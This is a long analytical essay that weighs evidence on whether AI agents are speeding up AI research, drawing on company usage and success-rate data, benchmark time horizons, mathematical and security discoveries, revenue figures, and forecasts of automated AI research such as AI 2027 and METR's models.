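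The use of AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation has grown extremely fast. Until June, agents there worked fewer hours in total than people did. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, and by October 5.7 per researcher. The median researcher's use cost more than $600 a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* similarly found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had been doubling roughly every month.

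These figures measure input, so an agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds as much to them as one that makes a discovery. Other measures are closer to research output but still ambiguous. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Posts declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team stopped its help sessions. Both changes suggest that agents have removed a real but fairly small bottleneck.

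The most informative figures are success rates. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) updated the data and added an index like Epoch's for its own models. The Rundown AI gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed delegated research tasks without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
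| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents would produce this pattern, but so would researchers who had learned what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If researchers delegated only these coding tasks at first, then changed the mix so that 39% of their requests were checks on training runs, the average success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

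Real requests are much more varied than that, but the example is plausible. OpenAI found that monitoring training runs was among the uses that grew most between January and August. However, researchers were also handing over more high-level work, and if tasks of a given length became harder, the table understates the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that its task mix changed. It could separate the effect of that change from the improvement in its models by giving each new model the same set of past requests.

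The September success rates had other weaknesses. An AI system judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. If those were mostly failures, the published rates are too high. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention, so counting only unassisted successes leaves out much useful work.

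A success rate of 46% can save time, but checking the agent's work and redoing failed tasks limit the gain. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, delegation makes the work 1.1 times as fast at a success rate of 23% and 1.5 times as fast at 46%. Even at 80%, the work would be only about 3.2 times as fast. The gain can be larger when failed attempts are partly useful, or when agents do work that nobody would otherwise have done.

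OpenAI's staff seem to value agents highly, but far less than they would if agents made them ten times as productive. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the smaller team with agents would do as much as the full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The true gain could be larger, because a team that needs people to direct its agents can't give up most of its staff, however good the agents are.

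Interviewees complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. As of August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote. If Codex's contribution was as important as they say, it matters more than any of the usage figures, because choosing ideas is the part of research where AI has been weakest.

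### Do benchmarks overstate real research ability?

Naam compared such company data with the time horizons that benchmark scores imply, using an 80% success rate. The best ECI score at the start of September corresponded to a horizon of 26.7 hours. According to Naam, this was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts OpenAI's at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9 minutes. Google's figure comes from the model card, or technical description, of Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario predicts.

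OpenAI's success rates for longer tasks allow a rough check. The table comes from fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's two rates, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are guesses about tasks much shorter than the ones in the data, but they are close to Naam's 12 minutes and barely grew in seven months. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not dramatically slower than METR's 3.6 months. The same records can therefore show rapid progress or near-stagnation, depending on which success rate is used.

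Naam's essay responds to three objections. One is that some delegated tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request is unclear or the idea behind it doesn't work. This could severely distort an 80% horizon. If 19% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete almost 99% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. With the typical slope from METR's curves, its measured horizon would then be about 32 times too short. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

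Impossible tasks would make the 50% horizon only about 1.7 times too short. But the best public models reached a 50% horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks in November, about twelve times the rough OpenAI figure. Impossible tasks could therefore explain most of the gap at 80% but only a little at 50%.

Another objection is that comparing OpenAI's records with the industry's best score is unfair because Anthropic may be far ahead. This is partly right, since the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when Naam compared each company's records with the scores of its own models. But differences between companies cannot explain the gaps that remain.

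The gap could also come from the choice of index, because converting ECI points into hours magnifies small errors. If ECI rises 14 points a year while horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. An error of 3 points would then change the horizon by a factor of about 1.6. But a 33-fold gap would require an error of about 24 points, the entire distance from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2.

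More of the gap may come from whose working time each measurement uses. METR bases its horizons on the times of skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on METR's own code. OpenAI's September analysis used an AI classifier's estimates of how long a person would take, and it is hard to know whose speed those estimates reflect. If they reflect a researcher who already knows the code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between about 2-fold and 7-fold.

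Even if the units explain most of the gap, Naam is right that a 27-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a company can leave an agent alone with 27 hours of its researchers' work. For a sudden acceleration, the slow growth of the horizon at 80% success matters more than the faster growth at 50%. As long as agents fail at one in five fairly short tasks, people have to check nearly everything, and the time this takes limits how fast each round of the feedback loop can go. The growth at 50% lets researchers hand over larger pieces of work, provided they have time to check which ones succeeded.

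## Discoveries and economic figures as signs of acceleration

If AI progress has sped up, discoveries and sales should eventually show it. These results are harder to arrange than those in benchmarks and company records, where somebody chose the tasks. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark's, but not on the answer to a question that nobody has answered. Customers who keep paying for AI are probably getting something useful from it.

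Discoveries may show an acceleration late. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that friends told the MIT computer scientist Dor Minzer on 11 September 2026 that OpenAI might have proved a famous conjecture in his field. OpenAI didn't release the proof until 6 October. Successes also get far more attention than failures. At the start of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten old mathematical problems, for under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The number of discoveries also rises with effort. A company that spends ten times as much on looking for software flaws will find more of them, even if its model is no better than last year's.

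### How many discoveries are enough?

Suppose a field makes ten notable discoveries a year, at random and independently of one another. The number in any period then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(n) = e^(−m) m^n / n!

Here m is the average number for a period of that length, and P(n) is the chance of getting exactly n. The average for three months is 2.5 discoveries. Doubling the pace would raise it to five, but even at the old pace there is about an 11% chance of five or more.

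| Period | Average at the old pace | Average if the pace doubles | Chance of at least that many at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 5 | 11% |
| 6 months | 5 | 10 | 3% |
| 9 months | 7.5 | 15 | 1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 20 | 0.35% |

Twenty discoveries in a year would therefore be hard to explain as luck. A real change can also be hard to see over a short period. If the pace has doubled, the first three months will still bring fewer than five discoveries about 44% of the time.

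Someone who notices a burst of discoveries first and calculates its odds afterwards is more likely to be misled by chance. Among twenty such fields, all still making discoveries at their old rate, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will have five or more in a given quarter, and the news will cover that field.

The calculation is also wrong if discoveries come in batches. Suppose an AI system solves five problems at a time, so that an average of ten discoveries a year means two batches. Twenty discoveries then take only four batches, and the chance of four or more in a year when the average is two is about 14%.

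### Discoveries up to August 2026

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, written for METR, Cunningham and Rush (2026) plotted every public series of discoveries they could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. They focused mainly on total discoveries, whether or not AI was credited, because AI can also speed up discoveries that people make themselves. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

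**Cybersecurity** showed the sharpest acceleration. The table covers cURL (a tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (which encrypts internet traffic) and two much larger collections of software. The fourth column scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Annual pace compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
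| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Luck can't explain increases this large, but more effort might explain much of them. In April, Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of access to its Mythos model for finding and fixing flaws, and other companies ran similar programmes. Many of the new finds were also minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew far more slowly than the number disclosed. Cunningham and Rush cite the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 10% more of these in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while disclosures of all kinds rose by 45%.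 Attacks can follow a disclosure by months or years, so the gap may still close.

**Mathematics** had probably accelerated too, though Cunningham and Rush found this harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. Ben Green's list of 100 open problems is a cleaner measure. Mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, a little under two a year. By mid-August 2026, people and AI had solved two more and half of another. If the half is counted as a whole, the Poisson formula gives about an 11% chance of solving at least three problems in that part of the year at the earlier rate, so the list is only weak evidence of a change.

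The number of solutions to the much longer list of problems left by Paul Erdős rose in 2024 and again in 2026. AI accounts for many of the 2026 solutions, but nobody has a good explanation for the 2024 rise. The dates are rough because Cunningham and Rush took them from the years of the papers cited on the list's website.

None of the seven data series on **algorithms** showed a clear acceleration. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of that gain is credited to AI. Gurobi, which solves scheduling and planning problems, became 13%, 9%, 13% and 0.6% faster in its annual releases from 2022 to 2025. The series closest to AI research is the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly. Progress stalled for most of 2025 and resumed in September, but the five contributions credited to AI made up a fairly small share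 of the progress.

Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, since AI companies often announce that AI has improved their code. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one piece of code used to train Gemini 23% faster. That cut total training time by only 1%, which means the code took up about 5% of that time. Companies may also be keeping their best discoveries secret. Anthropic made the public version of Claude Fable 5 less helpful with building frontier models, so outsiders in a speedrun may be using a weaker research assistant than Anthropic's staff have.

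### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

One of the seven flat series jumped less than eight weeks later. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians have been lowering the best known value of ω (omega) since 1969. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by 0.0024, to 2.3713. On 6 October, OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as the previous six combined. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the method uses a completely different approach.

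That was one result among hundreds. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results after an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts include the proof of the unique games conjecture that Minzer had heard rumours about. The conjecture concerns problems with many constraints to satisfy at once. It implies that for a wide range of them, no practical method can give even slightly better approximations than the standard methods do. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

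Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the hypothesis allowed faster methods, but only ones whose running time grows as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than that for every such c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a refutation that an internal Claude model had discovered.

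A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already shown that the other zeros lie at most 3/8 from that line. The full proof, by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm the next day that every step was valid. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Researchers had seen this problem as a warm-up for the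 P versus NP question since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

### What the cluster shows

These results are about as strong as evidence of ability gets. No training data contained the answers, and a fluent but invalid argument can't pass a program that checks proofs line by line. Twice, two companies solved the same problem within days of each other, so more than one laboratory has this ability. As recently as April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel had asked why models that had memorised so much had not made a single discovery.

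But the ability is uneven. OpenAI's model solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it attempted. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that none of the October results brought P versus NP closer to being solved.

The cluster is much weaker evidence about pace, because unsolved problems form a backlog. Once a model can solve a certain kind of problem, it can clear decades' worth of them at once. Suppose there are 4,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve, and that each new model can solve every problem up to a certain difficulty. The first model's limit is three standard deviations below the average difficulty, and each later model raises the limit by exactly one standard deviation.

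| Model | Problems solved so far | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 91 | 86 |
| 3 | 635 | 544 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,365 |
| 5 | 3,365 | 1,365 |
| 6 | 3,909 | 544 |

Ability rises at a constant rate, but the third model solves about a hundred times as many new problems as the first. Anyone counting solutions would see a sharp rise, then a fall as the backlog of unsolved problems ran out.

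The timing of the real results fits that picture fairly well. In its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announcement of 21 September, OpenAI said it had begun training a new model on 28 August and that the model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. When judging pace, those solutions are closer to one event than to a hundred. The proofs from late October and November are harder to treat as a single batch because they came from two companies over four weeks, but they are still only a handful of events.

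Effort and publicity pushed the count up as well. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot mode. If failed attempts took as long, each success required about 32 hours, which is still remarkably little for an open problem. But few people had ever attempted 4,000 open problems in one go, and a weaker model given the same treatment might have solved some of them earlier. Human researchers also published some results in the same few weeks that would otherwise have appeared later. Quanta Magazine reports that three computer scientists hurried out a milestone of their own on unique games because of the rumours.

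The theorems have little practical value for AI research. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's fastest version of the 3-SAT algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical programs use today. The new matrix method has a similar limitation, since ω describes how the number of operations increases as matrices grow without limit and ignores constant factors, which can be enormous.

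The skill AI has shown in mathematics might carry over to AI research. Patel's argument that the two fields are alike looks stronger after this autumn, because AI discoveries in mathematics went from almost none to hundreds in about a year and a half. But mathematicians usually start with a ready-made question, and checking a proof needs none of the costly experiments that hold back AI research. The speedruns are a useful middle case, because they are scored by time and involve real AI engineering. They had shown no clear acceleration by August. METR's favourable results for Claude Mythos 5.2 on a version of the NanoGPT task suggest that this may be changing, and an updated speedrun record would be better evidence of whether an acceleration is coming than another famous theorem.

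### Revenue, investment and GDP

Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is the hardest one to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year.

This apparent acceleration can arise even if neither company's growth rate rises. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold, 6.4-fold and 8-fold, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Whether this continues depends on where Anthropic's customers come from. If it has mostly been winning them from OpenAI, its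 growth must slow once few are left to win.

Anthropic's revenue growth sped up at the start of 2026. Revenue tripled in the first quarter, an annualised rate of 81 times. Todd doubted that this could last, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many new customers. The price of computing power had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Better algorithms could cause such a rise by making each chip more valuable, but so could programmers rushing to new coding tools, without any feedback loop.

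Investment is weaker evidence than revenue, because it reflects what investors expect AI to do later, and the data centres will exist even if those expectations are wrong. Its growth also hasn't obviously sped up. World Commerce Review cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. That growth, about 3.3-fold a year, is extremely fast but steady. Heavy spending can also speed up progress without any help from AI, and it can hide diminishing returns, because a company that is running out of ideas may buy more chips to keep up its old pace.

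The effects on the wider economy are still modest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Spending on imported equipment doesn't count towards GDP, so if a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that pays for imports, only $30 million counts.

A figure that small is no sign that AI is already transforming the economy, but it is weak evidence of what is happening inside laboratories. Statisticians generally value a company's in-house research at cost, so if AI made every researcher at Anthropic ten times as productive on the same budget, measured research output would not change. The benefit would appear only when other firms bought the resulting models and reorganised their work around them. Delays can occur at each stage, as with the software developers whose coding activity rose far more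 than their releases.

An economy past the threshold for explosive growth could still look ordinary for a long time. Economists writing in World Commerce Review find that if the feedback is only slightly above the threshold, runaway growth may take many decades to arrive. In another calculation, which ignores bottlenecks, they find that the singularity would come within six years if AI did all software research and a small share of the work elsewhere.

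## Forecasts and how they have fared

The three main ways to forecast when AI research will be automated are to extend a trend, simulate the feedback loop, and ask people what they expect.

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend. If the 50% time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from November's 27 hours, it will pass 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, in early 2028. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR's pilot study on the effects of faster AI research, gave only "under a decade" for research projects of that length. Applying the 2028 date to research assumes that a model able to plan and finish a three-month software task can also do three months of research.

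One bad input can also ruin such a forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and when developers could afford it, with a median date of 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243.

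A simulation lets the pace of progress change as AI takes over more of the research. Its designers have to state how quickly coding skill and research judgment improve and how much each one helps, so critics can challenge each assumption. Survey respondents don't state these assumptions, so when their forecast turns out wrong, it is hard to tell which belief about planning or research was at fault.

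### How AI 2027 got its date

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true in full, and co-author Eli Lifland says in the 2026 AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

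The calculation behind the date starts from METR's time horizons. The forecasters chose a horizon long enough for a "superhuman coder", then worked out when the trend would reach it, allowing for AI speeding up its own development. They also assumed super-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. The model gave January 2027 with their median inputs, and September 2028 when growth was assumed to be exponential instead.

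They justify the assumption by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon will then be infinite, so the trend must bend upwards before that. This may well be right, but nobody can work out from it when the bend will start or how sharp it will be.

The assumption also makes another unknown matter much less, namely the horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability is enough or whether it has to be 100 years. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours and a first doubling that takes four months.

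| Horizon needed, in working time | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 27 months | 20 months |
| One year | 42 months | 27 months |
| 100 years | 68 months | 33 months |
| Infinite | never | 40 months |

The answer to Kokotajlo's question moves the date by more than three years if growth is exponential, and by about one year if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

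### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced this calculation with a larger simulation, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its inputs include computing power, the number of human researchers and METR's trend. The simulation has three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers and may reach superintelligence.

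Runaway acceleration in the third stage depends mainly on research taste improving faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs it doesn't, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. But doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. The group estimated how quickly taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other skills, which is rather indirect evidence about taste.

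The new model forecast that the superhuman coder would arrive in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model had. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns in software research, and it had a bug. New parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for experiments each added about a year. The group said these changes to the model had affected its views more than new evidence about AI had.

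Super-exponential growth still did much of the work. When Kokotajlo switched it off and left the other inputs alone, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. The forecasts then moved earlier during 2026:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
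| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to METR's new task set and faster growth in horizons. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

By August the group wanted an alternative to time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extended the trend in coding uplift instead. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. A third method used revenue. All three gave similar dates, but the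 uncertainty was wide, with Lifland's 80% range running from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November revision

The largest change came three months later. Using METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had raised the company's pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

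Lifland and colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date, a median of February 2027, came from keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November.

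Using that filter means treating METR's rough estimate as a known fact. If METR was five times as likely to report such a figure when the speed-up really was 1.7 or more than when it was lower, a 4% chance of a speed-up that large should rise to about 17%. The slower simulations would still deserve most of the weight. Lifland and colleagues could fairly reply that a model that gave this speed-up a 4% chance was probably wrong. They looked for the flaw and reached no strong conclusion.

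They also caution that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, that the staff surveys behind one of the extrapolations may be too optimistic, and that all the dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Their largest source of evidence was METR's heavily redacted assessment.

### A model with eight inputs

Thomas Kwa at METR thought the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to time horizons. Changing the one input that controls super-exponential growth could move its forecast for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not use time horizons.

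It tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, so by Amdahl's law their labour achieves 1/(1 − f) times as much, or 100 times as much when f is 99%. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes the same multiple of effective compute as raising it from 73% to 88%.

A simplified version shows where the date comes from. If the multiple is 20, which is inside Kwa's range, and f was 38% in January 2026, reaching 99% takes about 4 million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes that algorithms become five times as efficient each year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 4 million-fold increase takes six years, so AI does 99% of the tasks around the start of 2032. The full simulation adds faster research, scarcer ideas and slower growth in computing power, and its median is also 2032.

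Kwa deliberately left out super-exponential growth, full automation and research taste as a separate skill. The inputs are educated guesses, and the exercise took about 15 hours. Even so, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

If AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, as Cotra estimates, f is already 90%, a level the simplified version of the model doesn't reach until early 2029. If the uplift is closer to the 1.7 times implied by OpenAI's staff survey, f is about 41% and progress is slightly behind that version's schedule.

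### Surveys and expert panels

Broad surveys give much later dates, which vary a lot with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Its median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not worked out what their answers implied.

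The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). In spring 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Together, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

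AI that automates AI research would not necessarily meet that definition, so someone could expect automated AI research in 2027 and AGI decades later. The panel's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check, and some look too slow. Experts expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability in 2030. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and even at METR's original seven-month doubling time it would reach eight hours by autumn 2027. Their forecast therefore implied a sharp slowdown.

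### Predictions beside results

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. They later raised this figure to 75%, and by August their estimate was 70–90%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Yet in November the same group calculated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. For a sudden acceleration, this feedback loop matters more than progress on benchmarks.

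The table includes a survey by AI Digest and a late-2025 expert and superforecaster panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the survey, and the panel comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
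| AI Digest survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| AI 2027 | OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year | about $20 billion |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Ryan Greenblatt | AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | about 1.7 times at Anthropic |

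The coding miss is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the test had 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers, and the best earlier models had each solved one. The last row is also uncertain because METR's range for Anthropic was so wide.

The LessWrong post on slower growth in time horizons predicted the slowdown for 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown was more likely than not in the next year or two, for the same reason. METR's November figures show no clear slowdown yet, but the forecast period has another year left.

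Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

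AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, four had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. A high failure rate is to be expected because the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions. It also counts predictions that come true late as failures. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 failed, but by August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged.

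### Within a year, by 2028, or much later

Cotra has published one of the shortest timelines to superintelligence. If the tenfold uplift at Anthropic keeps growing as AI improves, the acceleration compounds, and a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. The forecast depends mostly on that condition, and estimates of the returns to software research are consistent with the acceleration either compounding or fading.

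In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used a different argument to reach a slightly later date. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he gave at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He argues that AI research is mostly engineering, such as scaling up a system, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is becoming very good at engineering. In one of Anthropic's tests, models have to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

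Clark admits that AI had not yet shown it could invent radically new ideas. This autumn's mathematical results weaken that caveat. But Clark also cites a test in which models had to fine-tune other models, a task with more open choices. The best scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for human researchers.

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed course. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the findings concern only AI research. Superintelligence also needs skills in fields where data may be slow to collect, and METR's assessment does not address those skills. This is a strong objection to dates for superintelligence, but not to dates for automated AI research.

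Tadepalli's other arguments do apply to those dates. METR did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments as a major cause of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast, so less of the acceleration could be attributed to AI.

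Staff reports of huge uplifts also have strange implications. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. The figure fits a rule that working s times as fast is worth s² times the staff, because large teams duplicate work. A sevenfold speedup is then worth 49 times the staff, so about 2% of the researchers could match the full team working without the models. By the same rule, the OpenAI researchers who would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep AI are only about 1.3 times as fast with it. They were answering a hypothetical question, but their answers are hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift.

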